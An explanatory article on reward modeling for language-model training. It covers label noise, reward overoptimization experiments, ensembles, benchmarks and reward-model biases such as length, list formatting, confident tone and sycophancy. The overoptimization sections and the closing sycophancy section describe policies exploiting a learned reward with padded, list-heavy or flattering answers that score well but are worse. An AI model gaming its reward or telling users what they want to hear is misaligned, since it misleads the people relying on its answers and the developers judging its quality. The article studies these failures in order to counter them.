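|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.5% | 63.9% |
| Label smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Earlier noise correction | 75.7% | 65.9% |
| New noise correction | 79.4% | 70.1% |

Smoothing added almost nothing for Llama and about a point for Qwen. On UltraFeedback, with larger models and no added noise, it lowered both win rates. The new correction did better than the plain loss throughout, though its slip rate is treated as a setting to tune because the real rate is unknown.

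Classical corrections for wrong labels also give modest gains. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tested two on data with deliberately flipped labels. With the better one, the reward model explained 13.8% of the variation in answer quality on one dataset, up from 8.7%, and 68.3% on another, up from 64.2%.

The theory behind the new correction assumes that one answer in every pair is certainly better, so that all disagreement is noise. If 73% of people really prefer A and nobody mislabels a pair, a developer who assumes e = 0.2 infers a share of 89% and a gap of 2, when the true gap is 1. With e = 0.3, the inferred share exceeds 100%, and training increases the gap without limit.

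Corrections designed for random labeling errors can also fail on systematic ones. *Learning Where It Matters* tests Dr.DPO, a loss meant to tolerate noise. When 40% of the labels were reversed at random, its accuracy was 58.8%, slightly better than the plain loss. When 40% were reversed in a way that depended on length, its accuracy was 44.9%, worse than guessing.

### Filtering by an ensemble's confidence

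A developer can look for the wrong labels instead of changing the loss for every pair. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the recorded winner and loser. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the recorded loser higher even though they had trained on those labels.

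To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4 label a validation set. It agreed with 96% of the original labels for the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54% for pairs with an average near zero, and 16% for the 500 pairs with the lowest average. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels made the data useful.

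The developer can then delete the suspect labels, reverse them, or smooth only those. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried reversing and smoothing, and in some cases also trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the scores of clearer pairs. Policies trained with the resulting reward models changed more steadily, even without a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged their responses to hostile prompts clearly better than the baseline's, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

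*RLTHF* (2025) used a single reward model in the same way. It reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's scores, which were 25% of the Anthropic data and 20% of a summarization dataset. Policies trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

Gao and colleagues instead kept only the pairs of answers to which their "true" reward model gave clearly different scores. This improved results when errors clustered on close pairs, even at a threshold that removed over half the data. It didn't help against random reversals, which were just as common among the remaining pairs. The strictest threshold made results worse because it left so little data. In practice, developers have no true reward model to filter with. An ensemble that looks for labels contradicting its predictions can in principle also catch random reversals, since it can detect a reversed label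 on a clear pair.

### Repeated labeling

Developers can also have several people judge each pair and take the majority vote. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time. For a fixed number of judgments, however, it is usually better to label more pairs once each. By the earlier measure of how much data close pairs need, a three-person vote on one pair is worth 0.63 of an error-free judgment, while single judgments on three different pairs are worth 1.08 in total.

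Kaufmann and colleagues also found no clear gain from training with the ordinary loss on all four judgments of each MultiPref pair. Repeated judgments are more useful for measuring the slip rate.

Voting doesn't remove errors that annotators share. A vote among many of the hurried annotators would usually favor the long answer, since 56% of them chose it.

A plausible explanation for a choice is weak evidence that the label is right. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of answers and explained some of their choices. Four times, the page showed each person the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object 91% of the time, and in 21% of these trials they justified the choice with details from the answer they had rejected. The swap came after the choice, so the 91% doesn't measure how often the original labels were wrong.

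### Learned data weights

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) weight the training pairs instead of trying to decide which labels are wrong. Every pair starts with a weight of 1. After training a model, they measure its loss on a small set of comparisons they trust and calculate how that loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more or less during training. They then lower the weights of pairs that increased the loss, raise the others, and repeat.

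The researchers tested this on 155,577 comparisons by visitors to Arena, the model-comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The trusted set contained 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons. With equal weights, the loss on separate comparisons of the same kind was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from random guessing. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. When the researchers mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, learned weights nearly always restored the lost performance.

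Weighting also made cheap labels from a language model more useful. These labels matched the human ones 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of them to 45,000 human labels gave no improvement with equal weights, but with learned weights, training on the mixture worked better than training on the human labels alone.

The method uses trusted data that ordinary training lacks, so for a fair comparison Driss and colleagues let ordinary training use that data too. They tested several amounts, and each time the best result came from using 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and training on the rest. Weights learned with a half-billion-parameter model also helped models of up to 7 billion parameters, which saves computation. The experiments measure the reward model's predictions and rankings, not the answers of a policy trained on it.

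Learned weights can deal with systematic errors, unlike a correction for random slips. The researchers prove this for a simplified linear model in which half of the examples have biased labels and the method can pick the best subset. The method works there because the other half is labeled correctly and can be identified using the trusted set. If annotators had made the same error in the trusted set, the weights would preserve it.

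### Deleting minority preferences

Filtering can remove the labels of people who sincerely disagree with the majority. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short explanations and 30% prefer long ones. The reward model scores short answers 0.85 higher, so every label from the 30% contradicts it. If the developer deletes those labels, all the remaining labels favor short answers, and the gap grows without limit. The recorded choices would look the same if the 30% were mistakes, in which case deleting them would be right.

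In experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the reward models trained without cleaning scored best on the original validation labels. The researchers conclude that these models had overfitted to noise, but the models may also have been better at predicting what some annotators wanted. *RLTHF* treats its altered labels as the ground truth in its experiments, so a sincere minority choice counts as an error in both training and testing.

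Some suspect labels are hard to explain as differences in taste, which supports filtering. *RE-PO* (2025), which gives each label a confidence and reduces the weight of doubtful ones, describes a prompt that asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The answer labeled as the winner gave the right number, then continued with a long series of unrelated problems and got some of them wrong. The method gave this label a confidence of 3.7%.

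Reducing a label's weight instead of deleting it keeps some of the minority's influence. Asking the same annotator again before removing a label is a better safeguard, since a person with a firm preference will usually repeat it. When weights are learned using a trusted set, the choice of that set determines whose preferences count. A developer can at least see that choice and could build separate sets for different groups of users.

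### Why artificial reversals are a poor model of human error

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly reversing the labels of a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol, meant to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". The protocol represents only noisy labels, because reversing a label introduces an error only if the original label was right, and a pair has no single right label when people want different things.

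Human errors also depend on the answers, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of error separately for each pair from its features. In its simulations, the researchers deliberately limited the error model to features based on length, because a developer's idea of what causes mistakes will not match the real causes.

The stated noise rates are also misleading. They don't count errors already in the original labels, so a condition with no added reversals still has wrong labels. If 15% were wrong originally, reversing a random 20% makes 29% wrong. Researchers also sometimes use a disagreement rate as an error rate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) mislabeled 25% of pairs because human annotators often disagree about that much. But two people who each err independently on 25% of pairs would disagree on 37.5%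 of them. Even if errors caused every disagreement, an error rate of about 15% would be enough to produce 25% disagreement.

Reversing the label of each pair independently is especially unrealistic for long rankings, because it nearly always produces contradictions that no annotator's ranking could contain. A more realistic experiment would move whole answers up or down the ranking, more often when they are close in quality or have a feature that misleads people, and then split the altered ranking into pairs.

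## What happens when a model is optimized against the learned reward

A reward model can lead a policy to produce bad answers even if its training labels are all correct. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are pairs set aside from the same pool as the training pairs. Training a policy on the scores makes the highest-scoring answers more common, including kinds that were rare or absent in that pool. The comparisons give little information about such answers, so their scores depend mostly on how the network happens to generalize.

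### A rare answer with too high a score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers to a prompt. The starting policy gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time. The answers' true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the poor answer has a spurious feature that gives it the highest learned reward.

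Suppose the learned rewards are 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the fair one and 0.64 for the poor one. This reward model scores the better answer higher in 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, because nearly every pair consists of the good answer and the fair one. The exact solution for a policy with a KL penalty gives the following results as the developer lowers β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

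| β | Good | Fair | Poor | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 28% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 47% | under 1% | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 14% | under 1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the good answer mostly replaces the fair one, and both averages rise. Once few fair answers are left, the learned reward can keep rising only if the poor answer becomes more common. The true value then falls and ends up well below where it started. Because the learned reward rises steadily throughout, a developer who watches only that measure would miss the decline.

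### The gold-model experiment

Tracing such a curve with real annotators would take very many judgments. Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

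The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These models were proxies, or stand-ins, for the gold model. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell as optimization against the proxy continued.

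Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

R is the average gold score minus the starting policy's average, divided by the standard deviation of the gold scores. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) are fitted to the data separately for each method. A larger a makes R rise faster at first, and a larger b makes the gains shrink sooner as d grows.

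For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve depends on n, the number of answers sampled. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives these gold scores.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

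The score peaks at d = a/(2b), which here means about 150 answers, and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from a theory.

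PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL divergence of 10 can be far too much for one method and harmless for another. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from selecting answers by their proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold model, because its high proxy score is partly due to error. Gao and colleagues link this effect to the constant a.

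Random error of this kind slows the rise in gold score but can't cause a fall, because a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. The researchers expect the fall to come mainly from answers so unlike the training examples that the usual relation between proxy and gold scores no longer holds, and they link this to b. The rare poor answer in the earlier example has the same effect.

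### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. As the number of parameters grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, and a smaller b gives a higher, later peak. For reinforcement learning, b alone could explain the difference between sizes, with a held fixed.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

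Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as much data improved it substantially. But Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

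Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for such a rule with newer models. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

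The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation between training sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't show which of the two logarithmic rules is better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

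A simple model of selection explains why growth is so slow. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above. If each answer's true reward is an independent draw of this kind, comparisons can help a policy only by identifying good draws among the answers they cover. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can then gain more than

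σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the policy's average KL divergence from its starting point, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further stops helping, and with a tight limit on movement, more comparisons stop helping. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the KL limit by about log 2, or 0.69.

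The rule also held roughly when the researchers added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was looser. They increased the amount of data by using more prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more prompts from that of more comparisons per prompt. They also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a policy.

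### What a synthetic judge leaves out

A gold model is like a single annotator who makes no mistakes and has fixed preferences. Those preferences can't form cycles, and there is no dissenting minority. The noise that Aouad and colleagues added makes the model's judgments less reliable, but they still reflect a single set of preferences. These experiments therefore leave out the compromises between annotators that the Borda result describes.

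A gold model is also an imperfect copy of human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves cover only the gap between the proxy and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robot hand from Christiano and colleagues' work that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because people judged it from what they could see. If InstructGPT's contractors preferred answers that only looked correct, the gold model could also give those answers high scores. The answers could then start getting worse by the standard of what people actually want before the gold score falls.

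Proxy and gold models may also share errors, especially when developers build them from the same family of language models. Shared errors make the proxy look more trustworthy than it is.

The rise and fall also occurs without the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The same reinforcement learning formula fit those results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Skipping the separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although GPT-4, like the gold model, is a synthetic judge.

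### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer whose scores vary widely. Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data but with different random starting weights in the last layer and a different order of examples. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

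Suppose the ensemble scores bread answers A and D, and one of the five models badly overrates D.

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| D | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The mean still favors D, since one large error outweighs four moderate scores. The other two rules favor A.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when 25% of them were reversed. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

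Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but didn't remove it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, removing it took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, with a different random seed each time. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave them 25 reward models per size. On the two tasks with human preferences, summaries of Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, the 25 models' accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

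Two reward models from different pretraining runs nevertheless chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's answers diverged further during reinforcement learning on the summaries. Held-out accuracy had not revealed these differences because the test pairs resembled the training pairs.

Ensembles helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs. When the largest single reward models picked each summary from 64 candidates, the summaries had an 85.3% win rate over the starting policy, as measured by a bigger reward model. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and ensembles that differed in pretraining reached 90%. Pretraining a language model five times costs far more than fine-tuning one five times, so few developers could afford ensembles that differ in pretraining.

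Even those ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. In the helpful-dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. The members had all learned to give lists high scores, so their agreement wrongly suggested that the scores were reliable. Ensembles are good at flagging familiar kinds of answer that are hard to rank, but their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from the training data.

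Taking the lowest score also requires the members to share a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. Without one, the lowest score could come from whichever model's scores happen to run lower overall. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

### What a benchmark predicts

To choose a reward model without running a full training experiment, a developer needs a test that predicts the result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests.

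One area tests reward models on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct color above every incorrect answer and the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Large gaps among equally good answers would push a policy toward always naming the same color.

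The benchmark was difficult for the reward models of 2025. The top one, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5.

The researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, which covered mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. But picking from 16 answers is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of only 1.84, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a reward model would remain reliable under much stronger optimization.

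Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on preference pairs averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised the policy's average to about 60.3, so a higher benchmark score within this range made little difference.

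Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did worse in PPO. These had been built from a different version of the language model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

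### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as a result, a model can learn slowly from an accurate reward model.

Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C about bread a third of the time each and almost never gives D. One reward model orders all four correctly, with scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −2. Another wrongly puts C above B, with scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and −2. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the speed at which training favors an answer is proportional to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. For A, that difference is 0.01 under the accurate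 model and 0.5 under the inaccurate one, so training favors A 50 times faster with the inaccurate model.

Reward variance, the spread of scores over the answers that the policy tends to give, limits how fast training can raise the average reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise it by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound on training time is ten times higher. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single reward model is best for every policy.

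The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after replacing the answer pairs for between 0% and 100% of the prompts with pairs of the policy's own answers. A sixth model ranked answers exactly as the ground truth did, but with scores closer together. The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

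| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Exact order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The rise in true reward after one pass of reinforcement learning had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. Variance and accuracy together predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

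These correlations come from only six reward models. The negative correlations for accuracy are largely due to the sixth, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. They note that the relationship can differ for other reward models. The experiment shows that accuracy alone is not enough, but not that it is harmful.

High variance can also speed up training on an inaccurate reward. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise by a matching amount. In the first experiment, training on some of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the ground truth itself, but only for the first few passes. With longer training on these proxies, the true reward leveled off sooner and could start to fall.

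### The KL penalty and early stopping

The simplest countermeasure is to limit how far the policy moves. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO, policies at the same distance from the initial policy had the same gold score, whatever the penalty. A heavier penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the curve, much like stopping training sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

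Both methods limit good changes along with bad ones. In the example with three answers, the penalty keeps the poor answer rare but also stops the policy from replacing some fair answers with better ones. Coste and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale with a single reward model, where the penalty that stopped overoptimization also prevented much of the possible gain.

The developer also has to find the right stopping point and can't do so from the reward model's score. In the experiments, the gold model's scores showed where the peak was. In practice, people have to judge answers from several stages of training. If the share of answers people prefer to the starting policy's falls from 60% to 55% between two stages, the developer needs about 750 judgments at each stage before the drop exceeds the usual margin of error.

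Monitoring with a second reward model takes fewer resources, but it can fail to detect the decline. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which further optimization made answers worse.

### Fresh rankings of the policy's answers

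A developer can collect new rankings as the policy changes, instead of keeping the policy close to the answers in the old data. Annotators rank the current policy's answers, the developer retrains the reward model, and policy training continues. If an inflated score has made a once-rare answer common, that answer then appears in the candidate sets, where annotators can rank it low.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round covers d/k. Adding up the rounds gives

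R = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

so relabeling adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Two rounds instead of one add 0.69 × b × d, and four rounds add twice as much. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The assumptions can't hold for many rounds, because the formula would make the highest possible gold score proportional to k. The researchers did not test the prediction, and say that it must break down once the rounds become short enough.

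Razin and colleagues report some evidence of how such data affects a reward model. Using the policy's own answers for half of the prompts raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 64.0%, with almost no loss on the UltraFeedback answers. Using them for all the prompts added only two more points and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by nearly 13 points. Mixing new comparisons with old ones therefore looks better than replacing the old ones. But a model supplied the labels, and the policy's answers all came from its starting point, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of repeated relabeling.

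Each round also needs new human work, and training can't continue until it is done. Ziegler and colleagues found that careless choices can affect the policy before anyone catches them. The comparisons will probably get harder as the policy improves, because the answers become closer in quality.

New rankings can correct reward scores that annotators would disagree with, but not mistakes that annotators consistently make, such as choosing whichever answer looks more thorough.

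## What reward models reward besides quality

An audit of a reward model measures which features of an answer raise its score. The easiest way is to check whether, among answers the model has already scored, those with a given feature, such as greater length, score higher. But this correlation doesn't show that the model rewards length itself. Long answers often contain more facts and examples, and annotators may have chosen them for that content, so a reward model that scored only content would still tend to score them higher.

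### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual audit changes one feature of an answer, keeps the content the same, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. The average difference over many answers estimates the effect of that feature. Auditors usually have a language model do the rewriting, but language models also fix typos and tidy up the formatting, so the difference can include the effects of those changes too.

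Suppose a reward model takes off 0.5 points for typos and ignores tone. A gloomy film review with typos scores 1.0. A language model rewrites it to be cheerful and also corrects the spelling, and the new version scores 1.5. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that cheerfulness adds half a point. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) avoid this error by rewriting twice. They turn the cheerful version gloomy again and compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling and score 1.5, so the measured effect of tone is zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and affect the score separately from the feature being tested.

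People may like the feature too, so even a perfect audit of this kind wouldn't show that the effect is a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore showed the same rewritten pairs to people. It tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature and three people judging every pair. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, scored the same answers.

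The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, which people also liked. Some disagreement is unavoidable with so few judges. If each person picks the generally preferred answer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time, so even a reward model that always picked it would disagree with the majority on 16% of pairs.

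*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Across all five features in the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' (+0.36). A plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, so the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself, while people didn't like it once the rewriting had separated it from expertise. The paper calls the training labels human, but the Skywork collection also contains synthetic ones, so annotators may not be the source of every bias.

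### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied answer length using three datasets. Only one, WebGPT, had human labels. It contained 19,600 comparisons of answers to open questions, and annotators preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. But when a reward model trained on these pairs scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Training a policy on these scores with PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

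To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each group. PPO had raised the average reward by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from higher rewards at the same length. That estimate is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a heavier KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more. The total gain was much smaller, and 15% of it came from something other than length.

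A slight bias toward longer answers in the labels can have such a large effect because the reward model learned little else. Singhal and colleagues found that it had low confidence on most training pairs, and that its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. If a network learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, two scores would typically differ by just 0.23, but length would account for every difference. A policy could then raise its reward only by changing the length of its answers.

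The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of 156 tokens. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons and may have been biased toward longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers but won only 48% of the time.

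By 2026, some reward models were biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct one, both averaging under 200 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project favored padding. Several newer ones penalized it, which made them more likely to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

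On RewardBench 2, one of these newer models still had a correlation of 0.27 between score and length. An auditor who relied on that correlation would have missed the penalty on padding in the math problems.

### Formatting and style

The surge of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment was an early example of a formatting bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that annotators are partly responsible for this bias. When only one answer in a pair from the Skywork data was formatted as a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. People also liked lists in the rewritten pairs.

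A reward for lists can accurately reflect people's choices and still produce a policy they dislike. Each annotator compares two answers to one prompt and is never asked whether half of all answers should be lists.

Fein and colleagues found a less visible preference for the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. The study did not test the preference by rewriting answers, so the correlations may partly reflect real differences in quality between the language models.

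### Confident tone

People can also mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of answers and another mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because checking facts takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

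The researchers then used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously. They checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not fully independent.

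Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that people may instead perceive a good answer as more assertive. The evidence about errors is stronger because the researchers deliberately changed the tone. It shows how a confident tone could gain reward even if every annotator tried to judge accuracy.

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers. When the correct answer was hedged this way, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. A useful reward model would do the reverse, because the hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong.

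### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the researchers looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs better. The researchers then fitted

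P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. This simple formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

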